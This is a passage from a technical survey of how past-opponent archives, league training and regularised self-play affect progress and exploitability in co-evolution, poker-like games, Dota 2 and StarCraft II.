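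Suppose a robot scores 0.5 against every opponent before training. Training raises its score against the ten training opponents to 0.8 but lowers it to 0.4 against the other 70. Its average over all 80 falls to 0.45, so the new version ranks below the old one. The other 70 opponents act like the validation data used to detect overfitting in machine learning. They are not strictly held out, because the method uses them to decide which robots survive.

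Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, introduced the method and ran it for 150,000 generations with similar robots. They compared three versions, running each five times. The Standard version sorted the 80 opponents into ten groups by which robots they did well against, and trained against the best of each group. It also gave extra credit for good results against strong opponents. The Simplified version left out the grouping and the extra credit but kept the check against all 80 opponents. In the Vanilla version, all robots trained against all 80 opponents, so none were left for a separate check.

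The Standard and Simplified versions made historical and global progress, and the Vanilla version made neither. In the Standard version, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The corresponding scores for the final prey were 0.75 and 0.9. The robots' movements also became more complex up to about generation 90,000, as measured by how often the robots changed speed and direction. Adding an obstacle to the arena gave much the same results.

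By Simione and Nolfi's criterion, global progress in the Standard version lasted until generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. But progress had slowed well before then. Against the final prey, predators from generation 140,000 significantly outperformed only those from generation 30,000 or earlier. With just five runs, the test could easily miss smaller improvements, so the predators may have kept improving slowly.

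The Vanilla version's failure is surprising because its robots faced more opponents. Each generation paired all 80 robots with all 80 opponents, making 6,400 pairings, compared with 100 in the other versions, apart from their periodic checks. The speed at which the populations changed may explain the failure. The Vanilla version could alter all 80 robots in every generation, while the others admitted at most ten new robots every 100 generations. In those versions, older robots stayed until better ones displaced them, so the population itself may have served as an archive. Miconi and Channon make this point about their own algorithm, which removes an individual only after a set number of defeats. Unlike the hall of fame, such a population drops old strategies that no longer do well.

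The two robot studies together offer some indirect support for archives. Plain co-evolution made no progress over 150,000 generations in the 2019 study, while the plain Archive method improved overall in the 2025 study. However, the studies used different neural networks and different ways of improving them, and either could explain the different results.

### Archives that keep only some opponents

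A complete archive grows without limit and fills with near-copies. Researchers have tried several rules for keeping only the informative opponents, and each rule has a drawback.

A Pareto archive discards an agent if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Jason Noble and Richard Watson used this rule to select poker strategies in 2001. Their method outperformed an ordinary genetic algorithm, although Casas did not find the results remarkably good.

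With many opponents, the rule discards almost no agents. Suppose two agents each have an independent 50% chance of beating any given opponent. The chance that the first agent beats everyone the second beats is about 6% with ten opponents and less than one in a million with fifty. A single lucky win can also keep a bad agent from being discarded. Simione and Nolfi therefore consider the approach suitable only for games without chance.

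Nash memory, which Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed in 2003, stores the strategies that form an equilibrium mixture and their proportions. When the search finds a strategy that beats the mixture, the method calculates a new equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors it would need to store each move only once, whereas fictitious play keeps adding copies. However, the calculation needs the result of every stored strategy against every other, which means 4,950 pairings for 100 strategies. Simione and Nolfi also object that an equilibrium strategy doesn't necessarily score well against the opponents an agent will actually meet.

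MaxSolve, which Edwin de Jong introduced in 2005, limits the size of the archive. It rejects duplicates and replaces the worst members with better newcomers. A variant for the board game Othello did much better than training against random opponents, whose strength never increases. But it admitted a new agent only if that agent beat every member of the archive, a rule that works only when results don't depend on luck.

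For their noisier robots, Nolfi and Pagliuca changed the rule to compare agents by their average scores against opponents from ten different phases of the run. This version, Maxsolve*, removes an agent if another is at least as good in every phase. A prey that escapes only one unusual type of predator will have low averages in every phase, so Maxsolve* may remove the only opponent that exposes that predator's weakness. Maxsolve* worked best with a large archive, and its champions were not significantly better than those of the plain Archive method.

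### Whether separate runs became alike

Neither of the two later studies measured whether robots from separate runs came to behave alike, and their evidence is mixed. Simione and Nolfi report that training scores followed a similar course in all five runs of the Standard version, but different behaviours can produce similar scores. In the 2025 study, some champions could drive both forwards and backwards and switched direction as needed. This was more common with the Generalist method than with the others, but not universal.

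The champions also had individual weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a certain prey moved back and forth. A prey from an Archive* run defeated another predator by circling it anticlockwise, which repeatedly triggered the same avoidable attack. If all runs had reached the same general-purpose behaviour, we would expect fewer weaknesses of this kind.

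All ten runs with the 1998 robots moved between the same two kinds of predator strategy, but at different times, so two runs could look quite different at the same generation. A study that measured only the variance between runs in each generation, as in Core War, would miss that the runs shared these strategies.

The 2025 data would allow a better test. Each champion predator has a list of 40 scores, one for each prey, and this list corresponds to a phenotype in the Core War study. Repeating the tournament with robots from earlier phases would show whether the lists became more similar over time.

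### When co-evolution succeeds despite cycles

In the last few years, theorists have started to prove how long simple co-evolutionary algorithms take to find good strategies. Many of the proofs concern the bilinear game, in which one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and the first player receives

g(x, y) = xy − αx − βy.

The first player wants a high value and the second a low one. The equilibrium is x = β and y = α, and players who only respond to each other tend to circle around it. *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* (Hevia Fajardo and Lehre, 2025) studied an algorithm that creates several altered copies of x and of y in each generation, plays them all against one another and keeps the best of each.

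Hevia Fajardo and Lehre found that the outcome depends on how the algorithm combines the results. Take α = β = 0, so that the equilibrium is at zero, and suppose the current opponents are y = −1 and y = 3. Choosing x = 2 gives payoffs of −2 and 6, an average of 2, while x = 0 gives 0 against both. Scoring by the average therefore favours x = 2, while scoring by the worst result favours x = 0. They proved that with average scores the algorithm spirals away from the equilibrium, and the expected time to find it is infinite. With worst-case scores it still cycles, but it gets close to the equilibrium in polynomial time if it creates enough copies in each generation.

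Fictitious play also uses averages, but over the whole history of play, not just the current generation.

*Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* (2024) examines an algorithm that keeps only one pair of strategies, for a version of the game played with strings of n bits. The algorithm finds the equilibrium in about n^1.5 steps on average, then moves well away from it within about n more steps. An archive would keep a copy of the equilibrium strategies, but the experimenter would still need a way to recognise them among the others.

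*Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-Evolutionary Algorithms on Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Game* (Lehre and Lin, 2025) proved that an algorithm with a large population and a low mutation rate finds the best strategy in polynomial time, while algorithms with a single pair do not.

*A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2026) gives the first such results for turn-based games. One of its examples is a small version of Nim with six counters. Players take one or two counters per turn, and whoever can't move loses. A strategy lists how many counters to take when 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 remain. No matter who starts, 111121 beats 122112, which beats 121222, which beats 111121. Yet any strategy of the form 12\*12\*, where each star can be 1 or 2, wins every game in which it moves second. The game therefore has cycles among weaker strategies and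 a clear best way to play, much like the spinning-top games.

Benford and Lehre's algorithm stores a probability for each legal move in each position. In every round it draws pairs of strategies from these probabilities, lets each pair play, and resets the probabilities to match the winners' moves. For a game with n positions, the algorithm very probably finds an optimal strategy within n^O(s) games, where s depends on how the positions connect. For many games, s is constant or grows only like the logarithm of n.

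The bounds are loose. For square boards of Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a grid, the bound is of order n^15 games. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) improved significantly on an earlier bound of order n^5 log² n by analysing how strategies exploit their opponents' mistakes. Standard methods can solve the same games in time proportional to n, so the work aims to understand co-evolution rather than to win at Nim. The algorithm is also impractical for chess or Go because it lists a move for every position.

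The algorithm has no archive of past opponents, but it never lets the probability of a legal move fall to zero. A move that has almost disappeared can therefore return when it becomes useful again.

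## Poker and other small games, where exploitability can be measured

The Core War and robot studies scored agents against a sample of opponents, which can miss an opponent that beats them. In small card games, a computer can find the strongest opponent for an agent by holding the agent's strategy fixed and working backwards from the end of the game. At each decision, it considers every card the agent could hold, weighted by how likely the agent was to play this way with that card, and picks the action with the highest average payoff. The result is an exact best response, so experimenters can measure exploitability without held-out opponents.

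Papers usually report exploitability as half the duality gap, which is the total that the two players could gain by best-responding. This is what a best-responding opponent wins per game on average if it plays half its games in each seat. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a strategy with an exploitability of 1 loses every game to its best response. Some papers report the whole gap, so their figures are twice as large.

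Hidden cards make cycles hard to avoid. If a player bets only with good cards, the opponent should fold to every bet. That opponent loses to a player who bluffs often, who loses to one who calls every bet, who in turn loses to a player who bets only with good cards. Good play requires bluffing at the right frequency.

Many experiments use Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker with six cards: a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and gets a private card. The dealer turns up a shared card between two rounds of betting. The game has 936 information states, which are the situations a player can distinguish when choosing an action.

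### Averaging strategies in a game with several steps

Fictitious play responds to the average of an opponent's past strategies, but in poker, averaging them one decision at a time gives the wrong result. Suppose one strategy raises with a jack 90% of the time and then always bluffs again in the second round, while another raises with a jack 10% of the time and then never bluffs again. If a player picks one of them at random for each game, nine out of ten raises with a jack come from the first strategy. The player therefore bluffs again after 90% of those raises, whereas averaging the two second-round decisions would give 50%.

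Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, used the correct rule to carry out fictitious play in games of this kind. Let x₁(s) and x₂(s) be the probabilities that each strategy's own choices lead to situation s, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the weights of the strategies. The average strategy then takes action a with probability

σ(s, a) = [λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a)] / [λ₁x₁(s) + λ₂x₂(s)].

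In five Leduc runs of 400,000 rounds for each kind of averaging, the correct averages reliably came much closer to equilibrium than the simple averages, which gave noisy results.

This version of fictitious play calculates exact best responses, so it has to visit every state of the game in every round. The paper's second method, fictitious self-play, learns from sampled games instead:

1. The agents play one another, mixing their current best responses with their average strategies.
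2. Each agent uses reinforcement learning on a stored record of these games to find an approximate best response to its opponents' average play.
3. Each agent updates its own average strategy by learning to imitate a stored record of its own actions.

With 300 seconds of computing time, the exact method did better than fictitious self-play in ordinary Leduc but learned more slowly in a version with 60 cards. In a model of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

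### One network in place of the archive

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) replaced the tables in this method with neural networks. In the resulting method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), each agent has two memories and two networks. The sizes below are for Leduc.

| Memory | Contents | What happens when it is full | Network trained on it |
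|---|---|---|---|
| Recent play | 200,000 steps, each with a situation, action, reward and next situation | The newest step replaces the oldest | Best-response network, which estimates the value of each action |
| Own best responses | 2 million pairs of a situation and the action taken | Random replacement gives every past pair the same chance of still being there | Average-policy network, which imitates those actions |

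At the start of each game, the agent chooses to follow its best-response network with probability 0.1, called the mixing parameter, and its average-policy network otherwise. It adds actions to the second memory only in games where it follows the best-response network. Agents mix the two because they would have no new best responses to record if they always played their average policies, and would mainly face one another's latest strategies if they always played their best responses. Progress stalled with a mixing parameter of 0.5.

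NFSP therefore stores no frozen opponents. Instead, it trains an average-policy network to imitate the mixture of all past best responses. This network is also the strategy to deploy after training.

In Leduc, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, a level the exact method takes about 1,000 rounds to reach. When Heinrich and Silver let the second memory keep only recent actions, training diverged. This is a cleaner test of a long history than the Core War study, because only the memory changed, not the learning method. They also trained agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. These agents always followed their latest best responses and were highly exploitable, and even the average of their play over time did not approach equilibrium.

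NFSP also came close to the best programs of the time at limit Texas hold'em. It lost 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand to the three leading entrants from a 2014 competition, whereas folding every hand would lose 750 thousandths. Other researchers had essentially solved the game by 2015 with a specialised method, so NFSP's achievement was learning to play this well without expert knowledge of poker.

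The agent in these matches always took the action its average-policy network rated most likely. During training, this version lost about 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand to one of the three programs, while the version that mixed its actions lost about 50. A player who never mixes is usually easier to exploit, so the first version may have been less robust despite its better match results. Heinrich and Silver did not measure exploitability in this larger game.

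### Choosing the opponent mix from a table of results

Fictitious play gives every past best response the same weight, even if many are near-copies or obsolete. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that bases the weights on results. Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) keeps every past policy, meaning an agent's complete rule for choosing actions. Each round has four steps:

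1. Play the stored policies against one another and record their average scores in a table.
2. Solve the table for a mix of policies, for example its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mix.
4. Add the new policy to the archive.

In the made-up example below, a lineage has produced policies A, B and C, in that order. The table gives each policy's average score per game against the other two and against three opponent mixes. Latest-only self-play trains against C alone. Fictitious play trains against A, B and C equally often. The equilibrium mix is one sixth A, one third B and one half C.

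| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Latest only | Uniform mix | Equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | 2 | 2 | −0.33 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

Against C alone, A already scores 2, so training may just rediscover A. Against the uniform mix, B scores 0.67, so training may produce another B. Against the equilibrium mix, every stored policy averages zero, and a new policy can gain only by doing something none of them does. If no such policy exists, the mix is an equilibrium of the whole game. Copies of a policy also don't distort the equilibrium mix. With five more copies of A in the archive, the uniform mix would be three-quarters A, but A and its copies would still make up only one sixth of the equilibrium mix.

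PSRO may give some stored policies no weight, and new policies can then forget how to beat them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum weight. In the worst case, PSRO also has to store every possible strategy before it finds the equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, where it needs all three moves.

In Leduc poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster than NFSP at first, but NFSP ended up with lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because NFSP can learn the right mixture of actions at each decision, while PSRO picks a whole policy at the start of each game. PSRO did better than NFSP against a few fixed opponents, including one that played at random.

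Later work has tried to reduce the time and the number of games PSRO needs. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) avoids playing all the games for the table. In Leduc, it took well under half the time of ordinary PSRO and reached lower exploitability. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) trains several best responses from the same games. This worked almost as well as PSRO in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, but stalled at a higher exploitability in Leduc, where the shared games covered too few situations.

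The quality of the best responses matters as much here as in Core War. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes the policies as programs. In a repeated version of Leduc, results improved as the search got stronger, from a single attempt to repeated refinement to the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's policies had an exploitability of 4.4, compared with 58.4 for a neural version of PSRO. These figures cover only three test opponents, two of which always call or always fold, so a full best response might win much more.

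### How self-play can settle without stored opponents

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of exploitability so far. The methods that did best kept no archive of past opponents and relied on regularisation, which penalises an agent for moving too far from a reference strategy. This result challenges researchers' long-held assumption that an agent training only against its current self would fail in games with hidden information.

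Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) shows how this works. Both players use the current strategy πₜ, and the next one is

πₜ₊₁ = argmax_π [E q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/δ) · KL(π, πₜ)].

Here E q(a) is the average payoff of π's actions against the current opponent. KL measures how much two strategies differ. The term with α pulls the strategy towards a reference ρ, called the magnet, which often gives every action the same probability. The last term limits each step, and a larger δ allows bigger changes.

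Without the pull towards the magnet, small steps in rock-paper-scissors make the players circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. With a strong enough pull and small enough steps, they spiral inwards and settle. The latest strategy is then hard to exploit, so experimenters can deploy it without averaging it with earlier ones.

Learning that is pulled toward a fixed strategy, or magnet, usually settles near the equilibrium but not exactly on it. For example, if rock's win over scissors counts double in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With a magnet that plays each move a third of the time and α = 0.2, the solution is 28.9% rock, 48.7% paper and 22.4% scissors, and a best response wins an average of 0.065 points per game. The solution can be brought closer to the equilibrium by gradually weakening the pull, or by restarting with the solution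 as the new magnet. Restarting once in this example gives 24.9% rock, 51.1% paper and 24.0% scissors, and reduces the best response's winnings to 0.013 points per game. Restarting again reduces them to 0.008.

The magnet also pulls separate runs toward the same strategy. For a fixed magnet and a fixed α, the regularised game has only one solution, even if the original game has many equilibria. In the four-move version of rock-paper-scissors, runs could settle on moves 1 and 3 or on moves 2 and 4, but a magnet that gives each move equal probability pulls them all toward an equal mixture of the four. Neural networks may not reach that solution exactly, and if the magnet moves, the final strategy may again depend on where the run started.

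### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs to calculate exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc. The games were Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see their opponent's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn.

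The researchers tested seven methods in five games. In each game, they tried 50 settings per method and ran each setting three times, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings for each method and game ten more times, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

| Family | Methods | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient with regularisation | PPO, PPG, MMD | Lowest overall, with little difference between the three |
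| Regularisation with a moving reference | R-NaD | Matched or approached the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | Matched or approached the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| Best responses to an equilibrium mix | PSRO | High in most games; some runs solved ordinary Dark Hex |
| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Far from the lowest in every game |

In the four board games, the median PSRO setting had an exploitability between 0.99 and 1, so a best response to it won almost every game. The best tenth of settings still had an exploitability of about 0.72 to 0.80. In a separate check, MMD's estimated exploitability was about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. MMD's true values may be higher, because the estimates come from trained adversaries, but the gap from PSRO is very large.

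Learning errors don't explain all of the archive methods' weakness. The researchers also ran fictitious play with exact best responses and exact averages. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe, 0.19 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. The exploitability of CFR+ was below 0.002 in all three games. CFR+ is a form of regret minimisation that adjusts each decision by how much better other actions would have done. It also averages its strategies over time, so the result is evidence against repeated best responses to an equally weighted history, not against using past strategies in general. In ordinary Dark Hex, where the first player can guarantee a win without randomising, fictitious play found a nearly perfect solution.

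The study also suggests that ordinary self-play may have looked poor beside archives in earlier experiments because it was badly tuned. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, can include a bonus for keeping its actions random. The best average results came with a bonus weight of 0.05 to 0.2, while common software packages set it between 0 and 0.01.

### Newer comparisons and past selves as an anchor

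Because Rudolph and colleagues expected the archive methods to do worse and also tuned them, they published every run. They tested NFSP and PSRO only in their original versions. Both learned their best responses with DQN, while the winning methods used policy gradients, so the comparison changed the learner as well as the opponents. All methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps.

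Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, removed one of these differences by using PPO to train the best responses in NFSP and PSRO. Their own method, NashPG, keeps the current policy and one earlier copy, which serves as the magnet and never as an opponent. After a fixed number of updates, the current policy becomes the new magnet. They proved that an idealised version gets closer to equilibrium in every round, but the practical algorithm has no such guarantee.

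NFSP and PSRO still often converged more slowly than NashPG in games where exploitability could be computed exactly, and in some games they never matched it. NashPG also beat both of them on average at Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em. Training lasted 25 rounds in all games except Kuhn poker, so a method that adds one best response per round would have had only a small archive. The results show that archive methods did poorly with limited training, but not how they would compare with a much larger archive.

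The archive-free methods have continued to improve. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exploitability more than 15% lower than with PPO, PPG and MMD in several mid-sized games, using about 5% more computation. PSRO does better in some games. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), it came closer to equilibrium than the regularised method in a game with a continuous range of actions. PSRO could keep adding strategies to its mix, while the regularised method's single policy had a limited number of components.

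A fixed magnet causes trouble when most actions are bad, because it keeps pulling the agent towards them. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, use a running average of the agent's own network weights as the magnet. After each update, with θ for the current weights and m for the magnet's,

m ← (1 − τ)m + τθ.

With τ = 0.01, for example, about half of the average comes from the last 69 updates. When the agent stops using a bad action, that action gradually fades from the magnet too. But if the agent cycles between several good strategies, the magnet keeps traces of all of them. Past versions of the agent therefore influence training without being used as opponents. Averaging network weights isn't the same as averaging strategies, so this method has no guarantee like the one for fictitious play.

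Maidment and colleagues tested the idea in a version of rock, paper, scissors where players choose a move by walking across a grid and lose if they don't arrive in time. Their agent converged within 2 million steps, while the agent with a gradually weakening pull towards random play learned almost nothing for about 7 million. The running average was often less exploitable than the latest agent.

### What carries over to larger games

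The exact results show that an agent can become hard to exploit without an archive in two-player zero-sum games of moderate size. They don't rule out a benefit from adding an archive to a well-tuned learner, and they don't establish what happens in games with more players or in games where good strategies are so rare that random exploration hardly ever finds them.

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) comes closer to testing the archive itself. It trained agents on a larger game, a simple fighting game in which attacks, blocks and movement counter one another. One version drew opponents from an archive of past agents, and picked an opponent more often if the current agent lost to it. Other versions used PPO without an archive, or EMAgnet. All versions used the same network and number of training steps, and each was run five times.

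The archive agents beat all the others on average in direct matches. But when the researchers froze each agent and trained three new opponents against it, the archive agents were not significantly less exploitable than the PPO agents. EMAgnet beat PPO in direct matches but lost most often to the trained opponents. With five runs and little tuning, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the archive.

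The fighting game also shows that archives, like other methods, may not get agents to use a move that random play rarely finds. One special attack requires holding a button for 15 steps and then releasing it in the right direction, which random play does about 0.001% of the time. The archive agents almost never used it. A PPO version learned it briefly and then stopped using it. An archive could have kept a copy from that period as an opponent for later agents.

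*NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten adversaries for each agent and uses the strongest to get a tighter estimate of exploitability in large games. Averaging over the ten gave lower estimates, though the same method was still the least exploitable. In one case, the average adversary did worse than the agent's ordinary opponent in two of ten training runs. A true best response can't do worse than an existing opponent, so those adversaries had not trained enough.

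Exploitability estimates can also be so high that they barely distinguish the methods. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained adversaries beat PSRO agents in 97% of games on one side and 88% on the other. They won 96% and 91% against agents that learned together without an archive.

Success against people gives even less information about exploitability. DeepNash, which used R-NaD, reached the top three on an online platform for the board game Stratego (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used ordinary policy-gradient self-play for a real-time strategy game, and a running average of the agent's weights consistently played better than the latest version. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest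 human players 189–67 and 32–18. The human opponents in both games had far fewer games to look for a weakness in than a trained adversary would.

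## Dota 2 and StarCraft II, from past selves to a league

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are far too large for a computer to calculate an exact best response. The teams that trained agents for these games had to decide how often an agent should play its past selves, and whether past selves were enough. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent played its past selves in a fifth of its training games. For StarCraft II, DeepMind also trained exploiters, which are agents trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. An earlier experiment with simulated wrestlers examined how far back in its own history an agent should look for opponents.

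### How far back to look

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to wrestle. A wrestler wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. Both wrestlers receive the same penalty for a draw as for a loss, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum.

At iteration v of training, the agent faced versions of itself picked at random from iterations δv to v. With δ = 1 it met only the latest version, and with δ = 0 it could meet any version from its history. With δ = 0.5, its opponents at iteration 4,000 came from iterations 2,000 to 4,000. This window grows during training, unlike the fixed history length in the Core War study.

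The researchers then matched agents trained with four values of δ against one another, using 30 snapshots of each agent so that the results don't depend on a single point in training. The table shows each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
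| Newest fifth of the history (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version produced the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best range of past opponents differed between them. The humanoid trained on its whole history beat the latest-only humanoid by 55% to 37%, yet lost to the one trained on the newest half by 73% to 16%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early humanoids make useless opponents because they can't stand up, whereas even an ant that moves at random is hard to push out of a small ring. Training against the whole history can therefore waste time on opponents too weak to teach anything. The researchers seem to have trained only one agent for each setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

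They also found that long training against one lineage produced agents that did badly against opponents from runs with a different random seed. To counter this, they trained three agents together, each facing current and past versions of all three, and compared the best of them with the best of three agents trained separately. Joint training clearly helped the humanoid but made little difference to the ant, perhaps because ants from separate runs already behaved much alike. In general, though, different seeds often led to somewhat different ways of wrestling.

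### One game in five against the past

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five used copies of one neural network to control all five heroes on its team. It beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, but it supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). Playing past versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle other strategies because it needs only a few to beat its predecessor.

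Each past version i has a quality score qᵢ, and the system picks it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Every ten iterations, the current agent joins the archive with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version beats the current agent, its score stays the same. If it loses, the score changes to

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the system picks each version. A version that rarely plays loses more points per defeat, so on average its score falls by ηw/N per game against the archive, where w is the current agent's win rate against it. Suppose there are 100 past versions with equal scores, and the current agent beats one of them 90% of the time and another 50%. After 10,000 games against the archive, the first version's score has fallen by about 0.9 and the second's by about 0.5. The system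 is then about 1.5 times as likely to pick the second version as the first, and after 50,000 games it is about 7 times as likely.

Scores never rise under this rule, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, it plays that version more often only as the scores of other versions fall. The mix of opponents still adapts to the pace of learning. Old versions had very low scores while the agent was improving quickly, and when progress slowed, it played a much wider range of them.

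Berner and colleagues don't compare the 20% share with other shares when they describe the scheme, and they note that cost kept them from testing every detail. Other sources of variety may also have contributed a lot to the agent's robustness against people. The system randomised the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought, so even two identical agents played many different kinds of game.

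OpenAI looked for weaknesses in the agent by letting the public play against it for four days. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game, it won 99.0%.

OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the project's final code and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five. Rerun hadn't trained to beat OpenAI Five, but it won over 98% of their games. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96. More than twenty changes to its network and the game during training may have held OpenAI Five back. Still, it was far from equilibrium play, even though it had trained against its past selves and beaten the world champions.

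### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained AlphaStar in a league, a population of agents with assigned roles.

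Every agent began as a copy of a network trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then learned at the same time, and each regularly added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to the league. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players. The main agents were the ones DeepMind ultimately wanted to use. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

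| Role | Agents per race | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 1 | Current main agents; past main agents in half of its games if it wins less than 20% | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
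| League exploiter | 2 | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

Suppose a main exploiter discovers an attack that the main agents can't stop. Once it wins more than 70% of its games against them, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network. The main agents play the frozen copy often because they lose to it, and they gradually learn a defence. The next main exploiter then has to find a different attack, which is more likely because it started again. If it had kept its training, it might just refine the old one.

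### Giving difficult opponents more games

Fictitious self-play with equal weights spends many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) instead, which bases the weights on win rates. If x is the share of games in which learning agent A beats past player B, the chance of picking B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)],

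where the sum covers all N candidates. The standard choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that the agent beats least often. A higher p makes the preference stronger. The alternative f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents of about the agent's own level. Main exploiters use it, as do main agents that are struggling, because an agent may learn little from losing every game.

The table shows the weights for a league of three opponents, with each opponent's share of games in brackets.

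| Agent beats the opponent in | Equal weights | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of games | 1 (33%) | 0.1 (7%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.09 (21%) |
| 50% of games | 1 (33%) | 0.5 (33%) | 0.25 (23%) | 0.25 (58%) |
| 10% of games | 1 (33%) | 0.9 (60%) | 0.81 (76%) | 0.09 (21%) |

The effect is greater in a large league. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 past players but only 10% against one exploiter. With equal weights, the exploiter gets 1% of the games, so the agent can almost ignore it. Weighting by 1 − x raises that share to 8%, and weighting by (1 − x)² raises it to 45%. The share falls again as the agent learns to beat the exploiter.

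Under both rules, the agent plays no training games against an opponent it always beats, so training alone would never reveal that the agent had forgotten how to beat that opponent. AlphaStar therefore ran separate evaluation games to keep the win rates up to date. A forgotten opponent could return to training as soon as these games showed a change, whereas under OpenAI's rule it could return only after the scores of other versions fell.

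PFSP moves training towards the best worst-case result, whereas fictitious play aims for the best average result. It also needs only the learning agent's own win rates, while Policy Space Response Oracles solves a table of results between all stored agents. But Robinson's theorem doesn't cover PFSP, so evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### What past selves and exploiters each added

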